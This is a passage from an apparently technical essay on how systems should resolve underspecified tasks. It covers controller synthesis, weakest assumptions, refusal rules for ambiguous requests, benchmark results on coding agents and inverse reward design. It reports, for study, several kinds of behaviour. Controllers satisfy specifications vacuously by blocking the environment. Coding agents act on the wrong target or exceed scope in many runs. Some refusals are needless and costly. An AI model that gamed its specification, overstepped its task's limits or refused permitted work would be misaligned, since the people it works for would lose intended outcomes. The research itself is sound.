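| Handing over to a person | The controller alerts an operator before it fails | Many systems have no operator |
| Assume-guarantee synthesis | Each component works with any version of the other that meets its own specification | Sometimes no such pair of components exists |
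| Rational synthesis | The other components cooperate because it serves their own goals | The designer must know those goals, and the result may fail if another component changes |

A year later, Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015), in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, presented a method that they say addresses all four. They rank the levels of cooperation a controller can achieve. At the top, it can ensure both the assumptions and the guarantees. Lower down, it can ensure the guarantees if the assumptions hold, while always leaving the environment a chance to fulfil the assumptions. Lower still, it can ensure neither, but the controller and the environment could succeed together. Their tool builds a controller that achieves the highest level it can and moves up whenever the environment makes that possible.

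In this ranking, each level is logically stronger than those below it. The remedy for controllers that exploit a weak specification is therefore to pick the strongest guarantee that a controller can meet, which is the opposite of the weakest-solution rule. In the worst case, the computing time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification, as it does for standard synthesis in the full logic. People use GR(1) largely to avoid that growth.

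### Forbidding the controller to block its assumptions

A simpler remedy addresses only cooperation. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) keep the usual specification and add a requirement called non-conflictingness, which means that the environment must still have some way to fulfil its assumptions, whatever has happened so far.

Their example is a maze with three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the robots can only move between rows through the middle column. One robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. Another robot, which acts as a moving obstacle, is assumed to keep visiting the other two corners. The two robots can't occupy the same cell.

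Slugs, a standard GR(1) tool, produced a controller that waits for the obstacle to move to the upper row, then drives the robot into the lower left corner and keeps it there forever. The obstacle can then never return to that corner, so the assumption is false and the robot has no further obligations. With the added requirement, the controller instead waits for the obstacle to pass, drives the robot through the middle to the robot's own corner, and later does the same in the other direction.

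The requirement can be written in one line. Let L(f) be the set of all infinite histories that could occur with controller f, A the set of histories in which the assumptions hold, and pfx(X) the set of all finite beginnings of the histories in X. Then

pfx(L(f)) = pfx(L(f) ∩ A)

Every finite beginning that could occur with f must therefore have at least one continuation in which the assumptions hold. If the environment fulfils its assumptions whenever it can, both the assumptions and the guarantees will hold.

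An author could not require non-conflictingness by adding a line to the specification, because a specification of this kind applies to one history at a time and non-conflictingness depends on what else could have happened. It has to be a separate rule for choosing among satisfying solutions, which makes it a default rule. It also needs no facts about the author beyond the assumptions already in the specification.

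Majumdar and colleagues compared the two algorithms on larger mazes. The standard one returned a controller that blocked the obstacle every time:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard controller | Time | Non-conflicting controller | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states | under 1 s | 46 states | under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states | under 1 s | 1,401 states | 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states | 21 s | 5,799 states | 201 s |
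| 63 × 2 | 397 states | under 1 s | 14,259 states | 32 s |

The standard controllers are small mainly because blocking is easy. When Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle jump over the robot, which made blocking impossible, the standard algorithm needed 3,926 states for the 3 × 20 maze and the new algorithm needed 6,000. A rule that prefers the simplest controller, as program repair prefers the simplest patch, would favour blocking.

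Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert have since built controllers that also never prevent an assumption from holding, even when they could (*Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, 2024).

### What non-conflictingness misses

The requirement leaves the environment a way to fulfil its assumptions, but the environment may be unable to use it. In the maze, the robot waits in the middle of the lower row while the obstacle heads for the upper right corner. If the obstacle first has to return to the lower left to recharge its battery, the robot is in its way. The controller still satisfies the requirement, because the specification doesn't include the battery.

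The rule stops a controller from exploiting the assumptions the author wrote down, but it cannot supply missing ones. A vacuum cleaner that never blocks a door may still park in front of the cat's food, because the author listed doors and forgot about the cat. For some tasks there may be no non-conflicting controller, and Majumdar and colleagues leave open how to find a controller that interferes as little as possible.

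The rule also does not prevent laziness. If one door in the apartment is jammed, an assumption has failed through no fault of the robot, and the robot no longer has to clean any room. Krishna and colleagues address this by preparing a separate strategy for every possible set of working doors. Under each strategy, the robot cleans as many rooms as those doors allow without blocking any door. While running, the robot estimates from experience which doors keep opening and gradually settles on the matching strategy, which took at most a few hundred steps on their benchmarks. They prove that the method works in the long run if the environment is not hostile, meaning here that the robot's movements do not affect which doors keep opening, as long as it blocks none of them.

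The robot now has a model of its environment, though not of its author. That distinction is clear for doors but not for a flight stabiliser, another example from Bloem and colleagues. The stabiliser adds small forces to a pilot's commands and must keep the flight smooth only if those commands are well behaved, so it could satisfy its specification by provoking the pilot into erratic commands. The stabiliser's environment is a person it is supposed to serve, so learning how that environment behaves comes close to modelling its author.

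### Weakest assumptions

Sometimes no controller can meet the author's guarantees unless the author also makes assumptions about the environment. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, look for the weakest assumption that makes the task possible, because it restricts the environment least.

In their example, a controller must eventually grant every request. It must not issue a grant immediately after a cancel signal or another grant. No controller can do this if the environment sends a cancel signal at every step. Each of the following assumptions makes the task possible, and each is weaker than the one before:

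1. There is never a cancel signal.
2. There will always be another moment without a cancel signal.
3. After every request, there is eventually a moment without a cancel signal.
4. After every request, there is eventually a moment without a cancel signal or with a grant.

Assumption 1 is clearly bad because a controller built on it can ignore cancel signals altogether. Assumption 4 restricts the environment much less, requiring only that it stop cancelling for a moment if a request is still waiting.

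The weakest-solution rule works well for assumptions because weakening them makes the controller's job harder. A weaker assumption makes "assumptions imply guarantees" stronger, since the controller has to succeed in more environments. The same rule applied to the guarantees gives a controller that does almost nothing. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, a 2026 paper on repairing specifications after an assumption has failed, notes that a tool allowed to weaken both sides can replace the assumptions and the guarantees with "true", which allows any behaviour. The instruction to "choose the weakest" is therefore useful only if the designer also says what it applies to.

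Chatterjee and colleagues show that there is sometimes no single weakest assumption, and that in other situations finding it is NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method works in every case. In *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis*, Brenguier (2016) proves that there can be infinitely many sufficient assumptions that cannot be weakened further, none of which entails another.

Brenguier also gives the example of a program that sends data over a network that sometimes loses packets. An engineer might assume that the network never loses two packets in a row, but then the specification requires nothing of the program after two consecutive losses. Brenguier's method can replace this with a weaker assumption, such as that a packet will eventually get through if the program keeps sending it. The resulting program resends each packet until it receives an acknowledgement, which is what a sensible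 engineer would have written.

To choose between several weakest assumptions, Brenguier suggests asking the user for scenarios, which are examples of behaviour that the finished controller must allow. In one of the paper's examples, a single scenario leaves only one candidate. The running controller still needs no author model, but the author has had to provide scenarios because the rule alone did not determine which assumption to use.

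*A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae* (Cavezza, Alrajeh and György, 2018) proposes comparing assumptions by counting the histories they permit, instead of relying on the user to choose. For example, if three devices share a connection, one assumption might be that device 1 keeps requesting access, and another that devices 2 and 3 keep requesting it at the same moment. Neither entails the other, although the first seems less demanding. The measure compares roughly how fast the number of permitted histories grows with their length. This breaks many ties, but the assumption that permits more histories may not permit the ones the author cares about.

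### Permissive solutions

The museum's night-time rule was a permissive solution because it forbade only what the task required. For tasks of the form "never let this happen", a most permissive controller exists whenever the task is possible. If a robot must never enter a flooded tunnel, this controller forbids only the moves after which it could no longer guarantee keeping the robot out. Every other successful controller allows only moves that this one also allows, so this one is the weakest solution in the sense the default rule requires.

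Tasks of the form "make this happen eventually" may have no weakest solution. Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel, today or on any later day. A controller that allowed waiting every day would let the robot wait forever. But there is no weakest deadline, because any fixed deadline could be replaced by a later one. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a general result that a most permissive strategy exists only for tasks of the "never" kind. Most tasks that people give to machines require something to happen, so this seriously limits the rule.

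Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, apply permissiveness to assumptions instead. They require an assumption to meet three conditions:

- It is sufficient: the controller can succeed from any point at which the two sides could have succeeded together.
- It is implementable: the environment can fulfil it whatever the controller does.
- It is permissive: it rules out no history in which the controller's task succeeds.

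One example shows why permissiveness matters. The first player needs the game to settle in either of two places, and the second needs it to settle in a particular one of them. An earlier method would have assumed that the second player keeps moving on to the other place, which is enough for the first player but makes the second player's goal impossible. The permissive assumption requires only that the second player eventually stop making one harmful move, so both can succeed.

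These assumptions are not always the weakest possible. Dropping that requirement lets Anand and colleagues compute them in polynomial time, whereas the method of Chatterjee and colleagues has to solve an NP-hard problem. Permissiveness is probably more useful than having the weakest assumptions for a designer who wants to leave choices to other people, because it directly protects the outcomes that everyone could accept.

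### Best-effort strategies

If no controller can guarantee success, a standard tool reports this and stops. In *Best-Effort Synthesis*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin instead build a controller that follows a best-effort strategy, which is one that no other strategy dominates. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds in every environment where the other does, and in at least one more.

Their algorithm always produces a controller. The controller follows a winning strategy wherever it can guarantee success, and elsewhere follows a strategy that would succeed if the environment cooperated. They also prove that the algorithm's worst-case complexity is in the same class as that of standard synthesis.

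Aminof and colleagues avoid broken assumptions by considering only environments that fulfil the assumptions whatever the controller does, so a controller gains nothing by trying to block them. But this excludes assumptions like the one in the maze, where the obstacle can reach its corners only if the robot lets it.

Brenguier proves that the weakest assumptions that an environment can always fulfil correspond to best-effort strategies, which are those that no other strategy dominates. A controller that assumes as little as possible about its environment therefore also succeeds as widely as possible.

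Best-effort strategies are therefore not unique either. Suppose a courier must commit to a bridge or a ferry without knowing whether the bridge is open or the ferry is running. Each plan succeeds in a case where the other fails, so neither dominates. Aminof and colleagues write that such strategies cannot be ranked without further information. Assuming that the ferry always runs, for example, would settle which plan is more likely to work, but the courier still wouldn't know whether the author would rather receive the parcel late than pay for the ferry.

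## The case for refusing ambiguous tasks, and what refusal costs

A courier who can't tell whether the bridge or the ferry is better can also refuse the task, staying at home and reporting that the instructions don't specify a route. The parcel goes undelivered, but nobody pays for an unwanted ferry. The main attraction of refusal is that a system that doesn't act does no direct damage. For example, an assistant that refuses to clean up the desktop leaves every file in place.

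A system can also discover that two readings of a task lead to different results without knowing which one the author meant. For example, it can see that archiving messages differs from deleting them without knowing anything about the mailbox's owner. The other three rules pick a solution that the author may not accept, whereas a refusal leaves the choice to the author, who can restate the task, though this takes time.

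### Comparing the readings

The rule can be a simple procedure:

1. Generate several readings of the task.
2. Solve each reading separately.
3. Compare the solutions, by running them on the same inputs or by listing the changes each would make.
4. Return the solution if they all match, and otherwise refuse.

If Q is the set of readings and h_q is the solution to reading q, the rule is

d(*S*, *w*) = h if h_q = h for every q in Q, and no solution otherwise.

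Some programming tools already make this comparison. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) credits the tool ClarifyGPT with pioneering it. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) describes one version, in which a language model writes several programs for the same requirement and the tool runs them on generated test inputs. If the outputs differ, the tool treats the requirement as ambiguous and asks the user a question. Under a strict refusal rule, the tool could run the same check but stop instead of asking.

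*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), a study of code generation from ambiguous requirements, gives the example of an instruction to shift a number's digits "in a direction", without saying which. If digits pushed off one end reappear at the other, shifting 12345 by two places gives 34512 to the left and 45123 to the right, so the system refuses. But shifting 1234 by two places gives 3412 in both directions, so a tool that tried only this input would miss the ambiguity.

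The check also fails if the model interprets the instruction as "shift right" every time, because then all the programs agree. *Pinning Decisions* reduces this risk by having the model list the open points and write two programs that differ at each one, but the model still has to identify the point. *ClarifySTL* (2026) translates requirements into a formal language for signals that change over time. It generates several formulas, translates them back into ordinary language and looks for differences from the original wording.

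Solutions can also differ when the task is clear. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so these tools compare outputs instead. Checking whether one solution satisfies every reading would be better still. A locked door works whether or not the museum's "visitors" include burglars, so there is no reason to refuse. The mailbox task has no such solution, because the system cannot both keep a message and delete it.

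### What agreement guarantees

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, proved a guarantee for this kind of rule. Their system learns to translate questions into formal queries from examples. It keeps every translation scheme that fits the examples, and answers a new question only if all of them give the same translation. If C is the set of remaining schemes and M(x) is the translation of question x under scheme M, the system answers the questions in

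F = {x : |{M(x) : M ∈ C}| = 1}

and replies "don't know" to all others. The proof takes two steps. The correct scheme fits the examples, so it is in C. If every scheme in C gives the same answer, that answer must be the correct scheme's answer.

For example, suppose the system is given translations of "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". These examples don't determine whether "cities" or "in" refers to cities, or whether "area" or "of" refers to area. That leaves four possible schemes, but all four translate "area of Ohio" the same way, so the system can answer without resolving the ambiguity.

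The rule also answers as many questions as possible without risking an error. If two remaining schemes give different answers to a question, either could be correct, so any answer could be wrong.

In practice, that could still mean refusing a lot. Khani and colleagues tested the system on 280 of the 880 questions in GeoQuery, a standard set about US geography. Every answer it gave was correct, even though real questions broke some of the assumptions behind the proof, but it produced complete queries for only 59% of the test questions. The best ordinary system at the time answered 91.1% correctly, with no guarantee about any particular answer. Someone who could not tolerate a wrong answer might still have preferred Khani's system.

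El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the same strategy for sorting cases into two classes. They proved that no other strategy that guarantees zero errors can accept more cases. With a finite set of candidate rules for sorting the cases, the share the strategy rejects shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. With infinitely many candidate rules, it may not shrink. For example, when the rules separate the two classes with a straight line or flat surface, there are some distributions of cases for which any system that guarantees zero errors must reject everything.

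When a task has several readings, a solution that satisfies every reading in the set still satisfies the author's, provided the author's reading is in the set. But these learners answer more questions over time because each example eliminates hypotheses, and a single vague request comes with no examples. We therefore can't infer much about how often a refusing agent would be useful from the results about how often these learners answer.

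It is hard to ensure that the set includes the author's reading. A system can try to do so by generating more readings, but each one is another chance for disagreement, so adding readings can increase refusals but never reduce them. Sometimes no plausible list would include the author's reading. In Erdős-75, for instance, nothing in the printed problem pointed to the missing condition.

A system can also compare models instead of readings. In Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, an algorithm draws an output from one of k models and tends to accept it only if enough of the others would have been likely to produce it too. The algorithm compares itself with the s safest models, without knowing which they are. It accepts output y with probability

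(average of the s smallest probabilities the models give to y) / (average of all k probabilities).

The combined system abstains if it has accepted no output after R attempts. Kalai and colleagues prove that its chance of producing an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. Its chance of abstaining is (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to each output. If each of the s safest models produces an unsafe output once in a million attempts and R is 10, the combined system does so at most once in 100,000. With the same R, it abstains about 11% of the time when Z is 0.2 and about 90% of the time when Z is 0.01.

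The bound holds for any set of bad outputs, so a designer could apply it to outputs that misread the task. It would then protect against one model's unusual misreading, but not against a misreading that all the models share. Shared misreadings are likely if the models learned from similar text. Kalai and colleagues also warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little in their outputs, in which case the system would hardly ever answer.

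### How many tasks a strict rule would accept

Most real tasks leave many points open. Suppose a task has k independent open points, and that the wording settles each with probability p. A strict rule accepts the task only if the wording settles all of them, which has probability

p^k.

If each of a task's 20 points has an independent 95% chance of being clear to a system, all 20 will be clear about 36% of the time. A system that refuses whenever any point is unclear would therefore refuse nearly two-thirds of its tasks.

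| Open points | p = 0.99 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 12% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 0.5% |

For a system to accept 90% of tasks with 20 open points, p would have to be about 0.995. Few people write that carefully, and people would probably resent having to.

The independence assumption makes the rule look somewhat worse than it is, because some authors are consistently more careful than others. If half of them settle every point and the other half settle each point with probability 0.9, the average is still 0.95, but the rule accepts about 56% of tasks with 20 open points. However, about 89% of the accepted tasks come from the careful authors, who need the rule least.

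False alarms would lower the acceptance rate further. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, only about half of the requirements that models classified as ambiguous were ambiguous. The models had trouble telling an ambiguous requirement from one that was merely complicated. The share of false alarms would be higher where ambiguous tasks are rarer than they were in that test. More capable models may not solve this by themselves. *Pinning Decisions* cites earlier work in which skill at writing code did not predict skill at clarification, and clarification got much worse as the number of ambiguous points rose.

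### Accepting a few mistakes

A designer could relax the rule by allowing occasional errors, and learning theory suggests that the gain can be very large. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) analyses a learner that must never be wrong but may answer "I don't know". In one example, a bar has one patron who starts fights and another who prevents them. The owner wants to predict whether a given group will fight, but doesn't know who these two patrons are. With ten patrons, there are 90 possible pairs. The owner makes a prediction only if all the remaining pairs imply the same result. Otherwise, the owner says "I don't know" and waits to see what happens, which eliminates at least one pair, so the owner says this at most 89 times. In general, with |H| hypotheses, the limit is |H| − 1.

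The limit exists only because the owner finds out each time whether there was a fight, so the arrangement is closer to asking than to refusing. A system that refuses a request and never learns what the author meant will keep refusing the same request.

In Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, the learner may make one mistake, which lowers the limit from |H| − 1 to about √(2|H|). With 10,000 hypotheses, the learner says "I don't know" at most about 141 times instead of 9,999. A simple version of their method needs up to 200:

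1. Count how many hypotheses support each answer.
2. If fewer than √|H| hypotheses support the less popular answer, give the more popular one.
3. Otherwise say "I don't know", learn the correct answer and discard the hypotheses that were wrong.
4. After a mistake, fewer than √|H| hypotheses remain, and the learner goes back to answering only when they all agree.

The difference is even greater when one exception is hidden among many cases. If exactly one of 1,000 keys opens a door, a learner that may never be wrong must abstain on 999 of them in the worst case. A learner that always predicts "this key won't work" makes only one mistake. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) give a similar example with ranges of numbers in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. If there might be a second, rarely visited range where the answer is yes, a learner that may never be wrong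 can end up abstaining on every case. A learner that assumes any case between two known yeses is also a yes can answer far more of them and makes at most a few mistakes.

These results count every mistake equally, which makes sense for keys. But an agent's one permitted mistake might be deleting a production database, so its designer also needs to consider how bad each mistake would be.

### Which ambiguities matter?

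Suppose refusing costs r, a wrong action costs w, and the chance that the action is wrong is q. Ignoring other costs, the system should refuse when

q > r / w.

If a wrong deletion is 1,000 times as bad as a refusal, the system should refuse whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.1%. If an unwanted chart colour is only twice as bad as having no chart, the system should refuse only when the chance of error exceeds 50%.

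All three quantities can depend on the author. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that C. K. Chow's early work on rejection, in 1957 and 1970, focused on cases where the probabilities are fully known. A system without an author model does not have those probabilities. It could count readings instead, and go ahead if nine out of ten agree, but this treats all the readings as equally likely. Weighting each reading by how likely the author is to have meant it would be more sensible, but that requires an author model.

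A designer can avoid this by setting the threshold according to the consequences. For example, the system could ignore differences that are easy to undo and refuse only if the readings differ in something permanent, such as deletion. This works without predicting what the author wants, but it needs a measure of side effects and has that measure's problems. A designer could also list differences to ignore, such as variable names in a program, although this will occasionally fail an author whose other software depends on a particular name.

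If a language model generates the possible readings of the task, the system again relies on a model of people in general. A dictionary would avoid this, but it would also supply readings that no sensible person had in mind, and a strict rule would have to refuse because of them. I think a useful rule can do without a model of the particular author, but it probably needs some knowledge of people.

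The formula also shows that refusing is safe only if r is small. Kalai and colleagues treat abstention as safe by definition, which is reasonable for a system that generates images but less so for an agent told to "roll back the bad release" while customers cannot pay. If there were two recent releases and the agent refuses because it cannot tell which one is meant, the fault stays in place until a person intervenes. Goel and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car in unfamiliar conditions should hand control to the driver, but that works only if the driver is awake and ready to take over.

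Frequent refusals could also make people careless. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. People who approve nearly everything may not be reading the requests. Similarly, if a tool often refuses needlessly, its users may switch to one that never refuses.

### Asking, refusing and deferring

An agent that does not act can stop in several ways. Ji and colleagues distinguish three in UnderSpecBench, the July 2026 benchmark behind their study of coding agents:

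- Asking: the agent puts a question to the user that the user can answer, such as which of two servers to restart.
- Refusing: the agent explicitly declines or aborts without asking anything.
- Deferring: the agent only analyses the job, makes a plan or does a trial run, or otherwise stops without a clear question.

Asking, refusing and deferring all leave the surroundings unchanged, but they affect the author differently. A question gives the author an easy way to supply the missing information. After a refusal, the author at least knows that the job is not done. Deferring can be worse than either if the author mistakes a plan or a trial run for finished work.

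The benchmark's 2,208 prompts cover 69 jobs, each in 32 versions that combine four levels of clarity about the action, four about the target, and two levels of potential damage. At the clearest level, the prompt gives the target's full name. Vaguer versions use phrases such as "the old one", which could fit several objects. The environment and the correct action stay the same, so differences in behaviour come from the wording.

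Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of harness and model. These are percentages of all scored runs:

| Harness and model | Acted safely | Crossed a boundary | Asked | Refused | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 | 2.2 | 10.4 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 25.7 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
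| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 0.2 | 18.6 |

Agents crossed a boundary, meaning they acted on the wrong object or went too far, in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where they acted, or 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. They explicitly refused in at most 2.5% of all runs. The refusal figure is approximate because a language model categorized the runs without action, and a human annotator agreed with it on 85 of 100, but refusal was clearly rare.

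Vagueness about the target did the most harm. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that did only the intended job fell from 67.9% with a fully named target to 8.6% with the vaguest. Yet agents still acted in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest target, down from 70.9%. Vagueness about the action did less harm, lowering the share of acted runs that did only the intended job from 50.9% to 29.4%, because an agent can often work out what to do to an object once it knows which object.

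The agents behaved almost the same when a mistake could do more damage. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and 64.0% when it could affect a shared or production system. Refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%. A rule to refuse more readily when the stakes are higher would therefore change how these agents behave.

A conservative default rule could rely on facts about the system rather than the author. Agents exceeded the task's proper scope in 59.8% of runs involving shared machinery that controls deployment and traffic, and in 77.2% of runs involving infrastructure and monitoring. In the other seven areas, where a task usually changes one limited object, the rates were between 14.4% and 37.6%. A designer could require clearer instructions for tasks involving shared machinery without knowing who will write them.

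Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but making the action vaguer did not consistently have this effect. With Claude Code and Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 30.2% at the clearest description of the action to 63.1% at the third level, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent can easily see what to ask when the target is missing, but has nothing specific to ask when the aim is very vague. The rate also depended on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in its maker's own harness but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it deferred more often.

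For most tasks, asking seems better than refusing if someone is available to answer. The vibe-coding survey reports evaluations in which models' first-attempt accuracy rose by an average of 45.97 percentage points when they were allowed up to five exchanges with the user. A strict refusal gains nothing unless the author comes back with a better description.

### When there is nothing to compare

Huang and colleagues looked more closely at questions in AM-Bench, the October 2026 benchmark described earlier. Its 20,160 runs cover seven versions of each task: the complete one and six in which the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the restrictions are ambiguous or missing.

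Nobody answered the agents' questions, so a run that stopped for an answer usually counted as incomplete. Part of the sharp drop in completion when the goal was missing therefore reflects agents that sensibly stopped to ask. To estimate what answers might have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question:

estimated success = average of (1 − C)·J + C·F

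C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise. F is the average success of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. With complete instructions, agents both finished the work and complied in 76.5% of runs.

| Gap in the task | Runs with a question | Actual success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
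| Missing goal | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous restrictions | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing restrictions | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answers would have helped most when the goal was missing, because agents asked most often then. The estimates are probably too high, since they assume that asking one question recovers everything the task left out. Even under that assumption, most of the lost success is not recovered, because the agents usually didn't ask.

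An agent that doesn't ask a question may still not go ahead with the task. With one combination of model and harness, 112 of 141 runs with a missing goal kept to the restrictions but did not finish the work. The agent asked a question in 55 of these runs and nothing in the other 57. Counting all 112 as cautious refusals would be wrong.

UnderSpecBench and AM-Bench measure how agents behave but don't test a strict refusal rule. The UnderSpecBench figures suggest what such a rule could achieve with a perfect detector of vague targets. Refusing every task at the vaguest level would prevent the boundary crossings that occurred in about 54% of runs, while giving up the roughly 5% in which agents acted safely. But also refusing every task with a fully named target would lose safe successes in about 48% of those runs. A proper test would apply the same refusal procedure to clear and vague versions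 of each task and count both kinds of error.

Missing restrictions are harder for the procedure than vague targets. In one AM-Bench task, an agent has to find three times for a meeting and draft an invitation. In the complete version, the agent may not open protected profiles. The version with missing restrictions omits this ban and includes an instruction to use any "readiness or validation material" that seems useful. Every reasonable reading allows the agent to open a protected profile, so a system that refuses only when readings disagree would accept the task and could break the restriction the author intended.

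## The case for modelling the author after all

An assistant that understood people a little might have left the protected profiles alone. Whoever protected them presumably minded who opened them, and the assistant could find three meeting times without opening them. The default rules don't lead to this conclusion, because a refusal rule allows the task, and the rules about change and side effects don't exclude reading a profile, which changes nothing.

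Critics of default rules want machines to routinely infer the purpose behind a specification and act on it. They regard the specification as evidence of what a particular person wants in a particular situation. People already treat language this way. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning to reward functions.

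One argument for modelling the author is that a fixed rule ignores evidence about what the author wants. It has to treat two owners of identical mailboxes alike, even if one of them complained last week about losing an old message.

Another reason to model the author is that restraint can't supply something the author forgot to ask for. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the response was lost, so the module will charge customers twice. Making the module smaller doesn't help, and the request isn't ambiguous, so a rule of refusing ambiguous requests would let it through. The agent has to read the logs and realize that the owner wants to charge for each order only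 once.

### Inverse reward design

In Hadfield-Menell's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works well on a training map of dirt, grass and targets. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. If it follows the reward function literally, it gives the lava whatever score the function happens to produce, and may drive into it.

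Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat Alice's written reward as an observation about the true one. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that, in the setting they have in mind, lead to behaviour that is good according to the true reward. Alice's reward therefore gives information about dirt and grass, but little about lava. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, describes the designer as knowing the true reward implicitly.

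In the mathematics, a reward is a list of weights w, one for each feature of a route, such as how much grass it crosses. The robot does the following:

1. It starts with a prior P(w), which gives the probability of each candidate for the true reward before the robot sees what Alice wrote.
2. It works out how a robot following Alice's written reward w̃ would behave on the training map M, and records the average features φ̃ of those routes.
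3. For each candidate w, it calculates how likely Alice would have been to write w̃ if w were the true reward.
4. It combines this with the prior to get a new probability for each candidate.
5. It draws a sample of candidates from these probabilities and picks the route that does best in the worst case.

Steps 3 and 4 together give

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

where β says how good Alice is at designing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential term for every reward Alice could have written, so a candidate gains probability only if w̃ serves it better than the alternatives would have. Computing Z(w) exactly is impractical, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.

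Suppose three equally likely candidates give a square of lava −10, 0 and +10 points and agree about everything else. The training map has no lava, so all three fit Alice's reward equally well and remain equally likely. The robot can cross one square of lava or take a detour that loses 2 points. On average the lava is worth 0, so a robot that maximized its expected reward would cross it. In the worst case crossing loses 10 points, so the cautious robot takes the detour.

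The robot is cautious because it is unsure what Alice wants. If the training map had contained lava and Alice's reward had sent the robot across it, the −10 candidate would have been much less likely, and the robot would have been more willing to cross. A penalty on side effects does not depend on what the designer was thinking about.

The method still needs some fixed choices. The designer has to decide that the robot should plan for the worst case, and also has to choose a reference point for the scores. In the example, the reference point was a route without lava. If the designer instead gives the lava route a score of 0 under every candidate, the detour scores −12 in its worst case, because the robot might be giving up 10 points of lava as well as losing 2 for the detour, so it drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results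 with the average features from training. Choosing a reference point is a lot like choosing a baseline for side effects.

Their experiments used small grid maps with 5% lava. When the robot had a direct label for each type of terrain, inference reliably kept it out of the lava. Inference also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about a new kind of square. One sensor classified the square as a target, but the cautious robot went instead to a target that both sensors identified.

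A harder version replaced the labels with 50 numbers per square and had no indicator for lava. The robot still avoided lava when Alice's reward used the raw numbers. It did worse when the reward relied on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids pleasant surprises, such as a giant pot of gold that Alice never mentioned. For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will be important to ask the designer follow-up questions. They also warn that the method can't be expected to work unless one of the candidate rewards is close to the true one, and that it assumes designers make fairly simple mistakes.

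### Treating instructions as evidence

Alice knew, at least implicitly, that lava was bad, but the shop owner didn't know that the timed-out payments had gone through. Liu and colleagues built their benchmark, TiGanEval, around gaps in knowledge like the shop owner's. It measures what they call outcome alignment, the ability to meet a task's true requirements when the instruction states only some of them.

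Researchers examined 100 conversations between programmers and coding agents. In 56%, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have used the project or earlier results to infer 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. That is a good reason to look for unstated requirements, although an agent could not reasonably have inferred the other 48%.

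TiGanEval has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements that a program can check. The initial instruction never covers more than two of the five, and in 39% of tasks it covers none. An agent can discover the rest from the code, the records or experiments. If the work fails, a simulated owner describes one visible consequence, such as a double charge, and the agent can try again, with up to four attempts in all.

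Liu and colleagues gave agents the same partial instructions with two different prompts. The literal prompt told them to treat the owner's requests as the complete specification and to leave other defects alone. The evidence prompt told them that the owner might be mistaken and that they should investigate the project. Agents also tried each task once with a full instruction. These are the percentages of tasks on which five of the models met all the requirements:

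| Model | Literal, first try | Evidence, first try | Literal, by fourth try | Evidence, by fourth try | Full instruction |
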